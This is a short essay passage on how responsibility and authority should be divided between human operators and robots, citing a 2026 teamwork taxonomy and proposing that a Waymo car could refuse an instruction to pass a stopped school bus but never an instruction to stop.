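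Responsibility belongs to people and organisations, not robots, and those who chose the design should have a large share of it. An operator can fairly be held responsible for a failure only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent it.

The human and the robot do not need equal authority either. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), the robot detects a fault, the person typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. If the automatic safeguards fail, human override is the last layer of control. This is reasonable when a capable operator is present, but it provides no safeguard if the operator fails.

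A better way to divide authority between operator and machine is by which mistake does more harm. In the Austin case, Waymo could have let the car refuse an instruction to pass the bus while its cameras still suggested flashing lights, but not an instruction to stop. Waymo would have been responsible for that rule.
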